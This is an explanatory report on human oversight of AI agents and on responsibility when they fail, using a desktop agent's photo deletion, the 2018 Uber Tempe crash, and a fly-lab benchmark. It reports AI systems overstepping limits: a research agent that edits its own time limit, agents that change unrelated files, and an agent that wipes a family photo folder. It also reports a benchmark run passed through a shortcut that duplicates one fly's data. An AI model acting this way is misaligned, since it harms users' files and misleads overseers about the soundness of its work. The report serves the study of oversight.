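# Human oversight of AI agents: what must be visible, and who is responsible

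## Agents, deviations and the people responsible for them

An AI agent is a software system that turns a goal into a plan and carries out the plan using tools such as files, websites, command lines and other programs. A chatbot mostly returns text for its user to act on, whereas an agent edits the spreadsheet or runs the code itself. Human oversight of agents means supervising them so that people can recognise and correct failures. An agent is useful largely because nobody has to watch each step, but this also makes oversight difficult, since the agent can depart from what its user wanted without anyone noticing in time.

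*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer for the research institute Data & Society, describes an agent as having two parts. A large language model interprets the goal and breaks it into steps, and an action layer executes the steps with tools, memory and outside services. The plan may change during the run in response to errors or missing information. Unlike someone who uses a seatbelt or a sensor, who delegates only an action, a person who gives an agent a goal also delegates discretion, meaning the judgement about which procedure to follow. Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a person asks for and what the agent does.

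### How tidying a folder goes wrong

Suppose the office manager of a small firm tells an agent to tidy a shared folder where the firm has allowed it to read, move and delete files. The agent lists the contents, sorts them into categories, writes a script that creates subfolders and moves the files, and finishes with a summary. Commercial products work much like this. In Anthropic's guide to its desktop agent Claude Cowork, the user grants access to a folder and can add rules about what to keep, archive or delete. The agent then scans and sorts the files, reports its progress and lists the changes at the end.

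A deviation can enter at any point in that sequence. The goal "tidy" doesn't specify whether the agent may delete files or whether the accountant's subfolder is off limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats this ambiguity as the root problem. Because users rarely list forbidden actions, the agent has to infer its scope from context, so even a capable agent can finish the task and still do damage that nobody authorized. The plan may rest on a rule that sounds sensible but is wrong for this firm, such as keeping the newer of two files with the same name when the board approved the older budget. A good plan can still fail in execution because a script points at the wrong path. The agent may also work around an obstacle. Passi and Singh recall an example from the AI Scientist, a 2024 system from Sakana AI for automating research. When experiments exceeded the testers' time limit, the system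 tried to edit the code to extend it.

Something like the execution error seems to have happened on 7 February 2026, when the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete temporary Office files. By his account in NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, it deleted a folder with fifteen years of family photos. It did so through the terminal, which bypasses the Trash, and ordinary recovery tools failed. Apple's support staff pointed him to an iCloud feature that keeps removed files for 30 days, and he got the photos back. The news site Futurism quotes a screenshot in which the agent attributes the loss to a script that ran a forceful delete command on a supposedly separate, empty folder.

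If that message is accurate, the goal and the plan were fine and the agent deviated at the last step. The evidence is weak, though, because the account comes from one user's posts and the agent generated the explanation after the fact. Passi and Singh consider such explanations a poor substitute for proper records.

Test results suggest that the problem extends well beyond one family. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management cases. On system tasks, they made unwanted changes to the environment, such as installing software packages, in up to 53% of cases. These are the worst figures in each category, so they overstate what a typical agent does. More worrying for oversight, the agents still appeared to complete their tasks, so checking only the finished work would have missed the misbehaviour.

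### Which deviations matter

Many deviations are harmless. If the agent names a subfolder "Invoices 2026" and the manager would have written "2026 invoices", nobody needs to know. A deviation is consequential when the agent departs from what people asked or authorised it to do, and the departure causes real harm, is hard to undo, or makes the result untrustworthy.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for harmful side effects, has a usable test for whether there was a departure at all. An outcome counts as unintended only if all of these hold:

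- The instruction did not explicitly request it.
- A careful, competent agent could have completed the task without it.
- It violates a normal expectation about context or safety.
- It arises through a plausible misreading or an excessive use of delegated control.

Trivial outcomes and benign choices within the agent's delegated authority don't count. Deleting temporary files that the task generated may be part of the job, but deleting unrelated files in the same directory goes beyond it. Applying the test still requires local knowledge, because deleting old drafts is normal at a firm that purges them every quarter but could be disastrous at another.

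How much harm an action does often doesn't match how hard it is to reverse. Moving the documents for tomorrow's tender takes a moment to reverse but could still lose the firm a contract. Deleting the only copy of an old archive may hurt nobody for years, but it can't be undone. Such permanence is presumably why practitioners quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) worry so much about failing agents with "write access".

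A breach of authority can matter even if no files are lost. If the agent opens the payroll subfolder to classify it, confidential data has gone somewhere it shouldn't, and the manager can no longer assume that the agent respected its other limits. An unsound method is the hardest deviation to see. An agent that picks the final budget by its modification date may pick the right one by luck, but the firm would be unwise to rely on that method next time. Passi and Singh encountered a scientific version of this problem in their laboratory fieldwork.

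### Builders, deployers, directors and the rest

The builder makes the model or the agent product. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and sets its access, permissions and working conditions. The director is the person or body that gives the agent its goal. An affected party is someone outside these three roles whom the agent's actions reach. The overseer is the person the others expect to notice and correct a deviation, and is often the director.

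Law and research use several other sets of terms for these roles. The EU's AI Act uses "provider" and "deployer". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Act's first draft called the deployer the "user", which could be confused with the end user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) refers to developers, deployers and users. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) refers to owners, triggering users, deploying organisations and framework developers, and *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) summarises that study's categories as agent, owner, provider and non-owner. The matches below are approximate.

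| Role | Words for it in law and research | In the shared folder |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | provider (EU AI Act); developer (Mitchell and colleagues) | The company that sells the agent |
| Deployer | deployer (EU AI Act); deploying organisation (*Agents of Chaos*) | The firm |
| Director | user (Passi and Singh); owner or triggering user (*Agents of Chaos*) | The office manager |
| Affected party | non-owner, in some cases (*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*) | A client whose contract is in the folder |
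| Overseer | oversight person (Sterz and colleagues) | Usually the office manager again |

One company or person can hold several roles. A laboratory that runs its own agent on its own servers is the builder, deployer and director. *Incident 1441* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, lists Anthropic as the developer in the photo case and Davidov as the deployer. It also lists Davidov among those harmed, along with his wife and family. Davidov was also the director and, by default, the overseer.

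Mitchell and colleagues see that last overlap, where the person pursuing a goal also has to judge the safety of each step, as a central weakness of current agents. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, separate the two jobs. Operators work with the system in a "task layer", and overseers with assigned duties monitor that layer from outside. They define oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation designates and trains people. By that standard, most people who click through an agent's requests are arguably operators with no overseer.

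### Four senses of "responsible"

After a failure, people ask who was responsible and may mean quite different things by it. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate four senses, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, quoted in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), turns them into plain questions: what made this happen, whose duty was it to do something, who is answerable, and who is liable? (It adds a fifth sense, about how trustworthy a person or organisation is.)

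Having caused the outcome is the weakest of the four senses of responsibility. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. If the agent deletes the wrong folder, the script passes this test. The firm's grant of delete permission, the manager's vague instruction and the builder's decision to let deletions skip the Trash probably pass it too. An AI system can therefore be a cause, but Porter and colleagues assume that it cannot be morally or legally responsible, because AI systems are not legal persons and cannot choose to act otherwise. This widely shared assumption means that an inquiry has to continue until it reaches people or institutions.

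Duties attach to roles. Porter and colleagues ask that a duty be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. A duty to check everything the agent does is not achievable if the script moves four thousand files in a minute. The same difficulty arises for deployers. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* reports that regulators place responsibility on the deployer, and that practitioners respond that deployers struggle to oversee every agent they run.

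A person is answerable for what happened if others can rightly ask them to explain and justify it. Porter and colleagues require that the person was a cause of it, could have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Blame also requires that the person failed to meet a duty or a general standard of care, so someone can owe an explanation without deserving punishment.

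In Porter and colleagues' summary of the common law, a negligence claimant must show a duty of care, a breach, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the scope of the duty. They list causation as a necessary condition of legal liability generally, but *What's my role?* (2024) notes that the law can hold someone vicariously responsible for harm they did not help cause, as when an employer pays for an employee's wrong.

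Different people can be responsible in different senses, and this can lead to unjust blame. If the office manager approves a request reading "run clean-up script?", she is a cause of the deletion, and checking was her job. But if nothing on the screen showed that the script deletes folders, she does not meet the foresight condition. Blaming her alone would make her what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

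The opposite worry is that responsibility is spread so thinly that no one holds it. *Agents of Chaos* concludes that responsibility in agentic systems is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* goes further and, drawing on earlier work, describes tracing accountability to a single entity in a network of agents as "functionally impossible". That seems too strong. Several people can meet the conditions for answerability at once, as both Porter and colleagues and Sterz and colleagues allow. A long chain of agents makes it harder to find out what each person knew and could have done, but this is a problem of evidence that better records would ease.

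### What an overseer needs

Two accounts try to say when oversight is more than nominal. Passi and Singh give four components:

- **Knowledge:** an adequate understanding of the system's capabilities, limits and ways of failing.
- **Observation:** sight of the intermediate steps, assumptions and tool use as well as the output.
- **Control:** the ability to direct the agent, for instance by restricting its tools or forbidding certain actions.
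- **Intervention:** stepping in on time to pause, redirect, roll back or shut down.

Intervention depends on the other three. A pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell that the agent needs pausing.

Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, start from the aim of reducing risk and ask what a person must have in order to do that:

- **Causal power:** the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
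- **Epistemic access:** sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which action would help.
- **Self-control:** the ability to decide on an action and follow through.
- **Fitting intentions:** actually wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests.

The first three of these are also their conditions for moral responsibility, hence the slogan "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". So an overseer who could not see the problem, or could not act on it, was neither effective nor morally responsible for stopping it. Some evidence suggests that people see their own role in a similar way. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

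The two accounts overlap heavily. Knowledge and observation roughly correspond to epistemic access, and control and intervention to causal power. On both accounts, putting a person somewhere in the process is not enough. Passi and Singh cite Sterz and colleagues, so the agreement shouldn't count as two independent findings.

None of the four components in Passi and Singh's framework covers the overseer's own state. They discuss complacency and want deployers to provide time and training, but a bored or conflicted overseer could still formally satisfy all four. Sterz and colleagues cover this gap by including self-control and fitting intentions. Someone whose mind wanders during a dull shift lacks self-control, and a hiring manager who must also police the fairness of hiring may lack fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies this to job design and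 recommends stimulating tasks and autonomy, but concedes that designers may not be able to keep out people with bad intentions.

Sterz and colleagues group general understanding of a system and sight of a particular run under one heading. For agents the two need to be separated, because an expert on the product may still not know what it did this morning. They also give timing less prominence, treating it mainly as time pressure that can undermine the other conditions. They leave open how much of each condition is enough, which they consider a virtue because contexts differ, but this gives an investigator little to measure against. Their account also makes it harder to assign responsibility in some cases. An overseer who arrives drunk lacks self-control and would be excused if judged only at that moment, so one also has to consider the earlier choice to drink.

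### Before, during and after a run

The timing of oversight determines what it can still change. Passi and Singh call oversight work before a run "steering". For example, the manager can give the agent access to a copy of the folder, forbid deletion, or go through the plan with it first. Steering is the surest protection against an irreversible step, but it requires her to anticipate the failure, and spelling out every detail could take as much work as tidying the folder herself.

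Real-time monitoring happens while the agent works, usually through approval prompts, in which the agent asks for permission before it takes an action. A person can use a prompt to stop a deletion if it shows what the command will delete and if they are still reading prompts by then. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who keep approving requests stop paying close attention to them.

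Post-hoc auditing relies mainly on the action trace, the record of the agent's steps, tool calls and intermediate results. It may be the only way to discover that the agent chose the right budget for a bad reason, but it comes too late to save a file that has no backup. The chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works, can help an auditor, but it may not reflect what drove the agent's actions. Gaube and colleagues add a slower kind of oversight, in which developers look for patterns across many runs and redesign the system. This could reveal that the agent misreads "tidy" in one firm out of fifty, which no single office manager would see.

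An inquiry into a failure can begin with four questions. What was visible at the time? Who could see it, and did they look, since a log is no safeguard if nobody reads it? Who had the power to act on it in time to make a difference? Who had to answer for the outcome?

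## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018: a human monitor who was blamed

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had added its own experimental driving software to the car, a Volvo SUV. The software drove while Rafaela Vasquez, whose only role was overseer, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Uber was the builder, deployer and director, since it developed the software, ran the tests and chose the route.

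The software was much narrower than a modern AI agent, but the person monitoring it had much the same job, catching the mistakes of a machine that acts on its own. Few failures of oversight are so well documented. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had the car's data and video of the cabin, so *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the timing of most events to a fraction of a second.

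### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph, on the second lap of an 11-mile test loop, when its radar first detected Herzberg. Street lights lit the road, but there was no crosswalk where she crossed.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Software's prediction or action | Vasquez's gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | Down, since about 6 seconds |
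| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | Down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane | Down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane | Down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane | Down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Down |
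| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; a one-second hold on braking begins | Down, until about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Hold ends; alarm sounds; gentle slowdown planned | Road |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez turns the wheel, which disengages the software | Road |

The changing classification mattered because the software predicted an object's movement from its past positions and a typical goal for its class, and it discarded the past positions whenever the class changed. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow the lane, and that unknown objects would stay still. So it tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds while repeatedly predicting that she would stand still or move alongside the car. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people do this. It trained its operators with motorised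 dummies that simulated jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered real ones.

The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding it required harder braking than Uber allowed the system to apply. In such an emergency, the system held off braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber called this action suppression, and introduced it because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when there was no need. The system did not alert the operator when the hold began, so the operator had to recognise the emergency unaided. After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits permitted only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, even if braking harder would have made the collision less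 severe.

When the alarm sounded, the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg. It hit her at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The Volvo's factory safety system might have prevented the crash. Uber's test cars switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but the real system could have performed much worse than the simulated one and still led to a better outcome.

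### What Vasquez could have seen

NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found visibility considerably better than in the dashcam footage, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable because Herzberg appears only about two seconds before the collision. In a police test four days after the crash, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. That figure is generous, since the officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for. The sight lines are firmer evidence. When the radar first detected Herzberg, she was 350 feet ahead and nothing stood between her and the driver's seat.

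Whether Vasquez could have stopped in time depends on when Herzberg became visible. If an alert driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, as police estimated, stopping from just under 45 mph takes about 170 feet. By this rough calculation, Vasquez had to notice Herzberg at least 2.6 seconds before impact. If Herzberg was visible from 5.6 seconds before impact, Vasquez had three seconds to notice her and still stop in time. If Herzberg emerged from the dark only two seconds before impact, as in the video, even an attentive driver might well have hit her, though at a lower speed. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or mitigate it.

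The equipment in the car gave Vasquez little help. The system kept changing its classification of the pedestrian for about four seconds, which could have warned her early, but her tablet displayed only the route and the car's movement. The alarm sounded about 0.2 seconds before impact. Nineteen minutes earlier, she had taken three seconds to take control after an alert that the system was disengaging. That was a routine handover, and she could surely have been quicker in an emergency, but not quick enough to respond in 0.2 seconds.

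### Why people monitor reliable automation badly

Vasquez's inattention was extreme. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. One of these glances lasted 26.5 seconds, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Still, research on automation would lead us to expect milder inattention from almost anyone in her job.

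The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). As Mitchell and colleagues restate it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation degrade, so the operator is least prepared to intervene when it matters most. Making the system more reliable doesn't solve this and can aggravate it, because the operator then has less to do and less practice at doing it. (Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseers of AI agents lose skill in the same way.)

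Automation complacency is the decline in attention that comes from watching a system that usually works. Uber's operators had many opportunities to become complacent. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had records of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in that mode, but the test car struck something in only two of them, and in one of those the operator had already taken the wheel. An operator could nearly always have looked away for a few seconds without a crash.

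A passive monitor also loses situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding what matters in the surroundings. A driver maintains it by steering and braking, but a monitor who looks up after five seconds has to rebuild it from nothing. Vasquez had about one second to see Herzberg, grasp that the car wasn't going to stop, and choose what to do, and she turned the wheel only after that second had passed.

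Uber had made the operator's task harder. Until autumn 2017 each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to a single operator with a tablet, which let it put more cars on the road. The NTSB accepted that the tablet simplified the work but found that the change demanded more of the remaining operator and removed a layer of safety. A second person would probably also have objected to the operator's television show. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two operators per car.

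The NTSB called Vasquez's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but that can only be part of the explanation. She placed the phone in the console before setting off, and a show began streaming on it at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road. Boredom during that night's drive therefore can't explain why the show was started. If complacency made her careless, it had built up over earlier trips.

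### How responsibility fell

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it cited were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

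This is not a ranking of guilt, because the NTSB does not assign fault. US law also bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages. The phone and the braking rule probably both count as causes under Porter and colleagues' test, and the decision to drop the second operator might too. The NTSB addressed all six of its recommendations to institutions: the federal road safety regulator, the state of Arizona, the association of motor vehicle administrators and Uber.

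Uber's supervision of the operators who monitored its cars was especially weak. A camera filmed every operator, but managers checked the footage infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible infraction. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators using a phone while operating a vehicle. Company policy made this grounds for dismissal, but nine of the 18 got remedial training instead. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

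Only the monitor was held criminally responsible. The Maricopa County Attorney's Office had worked with Uber before, so it handed the decision on charges to Sheila Sullivan Polk, the attorney for Yavapai County. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no reasons, and her office offered no further explanation, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). She did recommend an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". This was a sensible question given the timing of the last few seconds, but she raised no comparable question about Uber's decisions. Polk wrote the letter in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings on the company's safety culture. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona when she wrote it, Fortune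 (2019) reported.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which ABC15 described as a felony with a minimum prison sentence of one year. On 28 July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Newsday (2023) reported that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Under the plea agreement, the offence becomes a misdemeanour if she completes the probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide how far Uber's choices reduced her guilt.

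### A gap, a crumple zone or a neglected duty

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in a 2004 paper on learning machines. If nobody involved can control or predict what a machine does, nobody seems to meet the usual conditions for being responsible for it.

Tempe is a poor example of such a gap. People had decided to discard the tracking history, leave out jaywalkers, hold back the brakes and send out one operator instead of two. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of classifications, but they could foresee the type of accident, since they had put jaywalking dummies on the training course.

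Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone, from a 2019 article, fits better. It compares the nearest human operator to the part of a car that takes the force of a collision to protect the driver. This matches the outcome in Tempe, where the operator was convicted and the company was not charged. But the term is meant for someone who had little control over the failure. If visibility was as good as the NTSB believed, Vasquez could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road.

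The opposing view is that she took a paid job whose main duty was to watch, and neglected it. FOX 29's *Driver in deadly Tempe Uber crash pleads guilty to endangerment* reports the prosecutors' central claim, that she was streaming a TV show on her phone. The case against her is stronger because Uber had trained her for three weeks, forbidden phone use, and told her to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Arizona law also prohibits drivers from watching television. She told the NTSB that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data show no interaction at that time. On this view, Uber's failings, such as not assigning a second monitor, don't cancel her duty.

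Whether Vasquez deserves blame depends largely on which duty she is held to. Staying fully alert for hours beside a machine that rarely errs may be more than most people can manage, and by Porter and colleagues' standard a duty has to be achievable. But anyone can avoid streaming television on the job. Vasquez breached that duty, so it seems fair to blame her. It seems much less fair to blame only her, because Uber chose to make one person the main safeguard in an emergency and kept checking rarely even after its own footage showed that operators used their phones. It had months to reconsider those choices.

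### Answerability without fault

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) shifts attention away from the moment of failure. It starts with agents that nobody could sensibly watch step by step. In its example, a research-group leader has an agent that handles dozens of emails and meeting requests an hour. Each refusal is reasonable on its own, but after a week the agent has turned away mostly students who needed supervision. Approving every decision would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but reviewing only aggregate patterns afterwards is too coarse to protect what she cares about, such as mentoring.

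Baum and colleagues conclude that much of the work of oversight has to happen before and after the run. Beforehand, the principal (their word for the director) sets out what the agent should pursue, what it may and may not do, which considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand control back to a person. Afterwards she inspects the record and revises those terms. A person can still intervene during the run, but on conditions the principal has fixed in advance. They draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervision as planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning, and consider monitoring the hardest of these to do well for long.

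Like Porter and colleagues, they separate answerability from blame. In their view, a principal can answer to the people her agent has harmed by showing that nothing was wrong with what happened, which is a justification, or by offering an excuse, in which she concedes the fault but explains why blaming her would be unfair. She is open to blame only if both fail.

More controversially, they make this answerability strict, so that it holds even if she did everything right. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and that they have no such opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's earlier reply, which distinguishes the chance to react in the situation from the earlier chance to take precautions. Anyone whose role includes guarding against a type of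 harm has had the chance to take precautions, even if the particular harm came as a surprise. They also deny that making one person more responsible leaves less responsibility for the rest. If the principal and the provider both have to answer for a harm, each has to answer for it fully.

In the Tempe case, Uber said it had put a hold on braking because of the risk of false alarms, but it later removed the hold and reported no increase in false alarms at its new maximum speed of 25 mph. The comparison is imperfect, because Uber had previously tested at up to 45 mph. Uber said it had disabled the Volvo system because of radar interference, which its engineers and Volvo's then resolved by changing the frequency of Uber's radars. Both problems seem to have been easier to solve than the original design implied. Even on Shoemaker's stricter terms, Uber has to answer for the accident, because this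 kind of accident was foreseeable.

Baum and colleagues developed their account for a single person directing an agent and say that extending it to institutions needs further work, but the party with the most to answer for in Tempe was a company. They also set aside the question of who must compensate whom. Uber explained its decisions in detail to the NTSB, but that agency by design does not assign fault, and the prosecutor who could have charged the company cleared it without giving reasons. A case can have many answerable parties without anyone in authority making them answer. Baum and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that documents and inspection schedules may create only an illusion of control, and Uber's phone policy and cabin cameras also gave the appearance of oversight.

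### From a car to a software agent

Builders of AI agents, like builders of self-driving cars, may leave the hardest cases to a person if they can count on one as a safeguard. Uber's software handed the monitor the emergencies it could not resolve, with almost no time left. A software agent can do something similar by asking a person to approve a long script whose one dangerous line is hard to spot. The trade-off behind Uber's braking rule also applies to agents. People learn to ignore frequent warnings, but a system tuned to avoid false alarms may give its first warning when the harm is already under way.

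About five seconds passed between the car's first detection of Herzberg and the impact, whereas an agent may run for hours, and its user can often pause it without losing anything. But the user doesn't always have hours to intervene, because a delete command can finish faster than a car crash. Harm can also build up so gradually that there is no obvious moment for an alarm, as it does for the students in Baum and colleagues' example.

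Vasquez also had an easier monitoring task than someone overseeing an AI agent. She had to notice whether something was in the car's way, and she could check through the windscreen without relying on the software. An agent's overseer has to watch for many kinds of deviation, from a breach of confidentiality to an unsound method, and often sees only what the agent displays. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can independently see what is happening. By that standard, a safety driver with a clear view of the road is better placed than most people who use agents.

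The changes Uber made after the crash are probably the most useful part of the case for designers of agents. Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the hold on its own system's braking and lowered the maximum speed. These three changes protect pedestrians even when the operator fails. Similarly, having an agent work on a copy of the files or denying it permission to delete limits the damage when the person overseeing it misses a mistake. The chime is harder to imitate, because a camera can detect whether someone is facing a screen but not whether they understand the script on it.

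The argument that the monitor neglected her duty applies least well to people who oversee AI agents. Vasquez had weeks of training, a written ban on phones and a job that consisted of watching. An office manager who approves an agent's clean-up script probably has none of these, and may not know that anyone regards her as the overseer.

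## A fruit fly laboratory: correct results from the wrong method

Unlike the failure in Tempe, which was obvious immediately, an error in data analysis may never be noticed, because an agent can use the wrong method and still get the right number. Passi and Singh saw this during fieldwork at a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists study how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research work.

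The team turns pieces of that work into benchmark tasks, such as computing a summary statistic or drawing a plot, and can rerun them with different agents and prompts. It wants to know whether an agent can complete a well-defined task using methods that scientists would accept as sound. The researchers set the conditions, start the run, and examine the outputs and logs afterwards, but they don't watch the agents continuously. The laboratory is both deployer and director, and the lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, does much of the overseeing.

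Scientific work suits a study of oversight because scientists have to justify both their results and how they reached them. Passi and Singh distinguish a method, an agreed and often validated way of doing a task, from an agent's "working", the steps it happens to take. The working may include shortcuts and substitutions that nobody can see in the final result.

The evidence is narrow, though. The detailed episodes all come from one laboratory, and the fieldnotes date from October to December 2025, so the agents were older than today's. Passi and Singh don't count how often each error occurred. A benchmarking team has an easier job than most overseers, since it knows roughly what the answer should be and has set aside time to look for mistakes.

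### One fly in place of the group

In the underlying experiment, researchers filmed fruit flies while a small LED turned on and off. Tracking software estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame, and the agent had to compare the speeds with the light on and off. The laboratory normally averages each fly's speeds for each condition first, then averages across the flies.

The agent produced a tidy file with values within the benchmark's tolerance, the largest gap it accepts from the expected answer, and the team initially counted the run as a success. When the researchers reviewed the agent's method, they found that it had skipped the per-fly step. It had picked one fly with a heavily labelled track and in effect duplicated that fly's data for all the others. Ryo called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

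The table below uses invented numbers to show how this can happen. Suppose the benchmark accepts errors of up to 0.3 mm per second.

| Fly (invented data) | Speed, light off (mm/s) | Speed, light on (mm/s) | Difference (mm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 14.0 | +8.0 |
| B | 9.8 | 11.9 | +2.1 |
| C | 8.2 | 13.1 | +4.9 |
| D | 5.0 | 16.0 | +11.0 |
| E | 11.0 | 10.0 | −1.0 |
| **Correct group average** | **8.0** | **13.0** | **+5.0** |
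| **Agent's answer, using only fly C** | **8.2** | **13.1** | **+4.9** |

Fly C happens to be close to the group average, so the agent passes. With any other fly it would have failed.

The shortcut also removes the variation between flies. Fly D speeds up a lot when the light comes on, and fly E slows down. The 95% confidence interval for the five flies' average change is about −0.9 to 10.9 mm per second, so these data don't establish that the light affects speed. But if a colleague ran the same calculation on the agent's duplicated data, every fly would seem to respond identically and the effect would look certain.

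A tougher output check could have caught the shortcut. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on fly-behaviour analysis. For many tasks, they gave an agent three videos to develop its solution, then ran it on 44. A full pass usually required success on at least 95% of them. An agent that relies on a lucky choice of fly would almost certainly fail such a test. They also worked with domain scientists to set tolerances, based on how much valid solutions differ and how sensitive later analyses are to errors. A careless tolerance can let badly wrong answers pass. They criticise an earlier benchmark for accepting an average error of 30 cells in a counting task where some images contained only nine. Another option is to grade the procedure itself. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for analysing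 microscope images, reports a process score separately from its outcome score.

But these output checks need a reference answer, which a scientist who delegates a new analysis doesn't have. The reference can also be wrong. After agents kept failing on the same experiments, Horstmann and colleagues found flipped coordinates in one of their reference answers. They also found errors in a scientist's definitions that had gone unnoticed through several rounds of peer review.

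In the stand-in fly case, the records contained the evidence, and the team read them and had the authority to fail the run. The error harmed nobody, so nobody had to answer for it. In a published study, the same error could have misled every researcher who relied on the result.

### Leg plots and a one-frame shift

Another benchmark task asked the agent to classify each moment of a fly's leg movement as stance, when the leg is on the ground, or swing, when it is in the air. The analysis has to proceed in a fixed order:

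1. Computer vision software locates the leg tips in each frame and records their coordinates.
2. The agent converts position into velocity.
3. It smooths the velocity, because noise would otherwise make the labels flicker between swing and stance.
4. It applies a cutoff. In Ryo's words, "Below 20, it's on the ground. Above 20, it's moving."
5. It keeps only the frames that a second file marks as walking, because a grooming fly also moves its legs.

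Ryo checks the analysis with simple plots. The first traces the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls, and if they don't, something has already gone wrong. The second plot shows the velocity, with a dotted line at the cutoff and shaded bands marking when the fly is walking. Ryo accepts that a trained classifier could also separate swing from stance, perhaps using posture or neighbouring frames, but the advantage of the cutoff is that he can see it.

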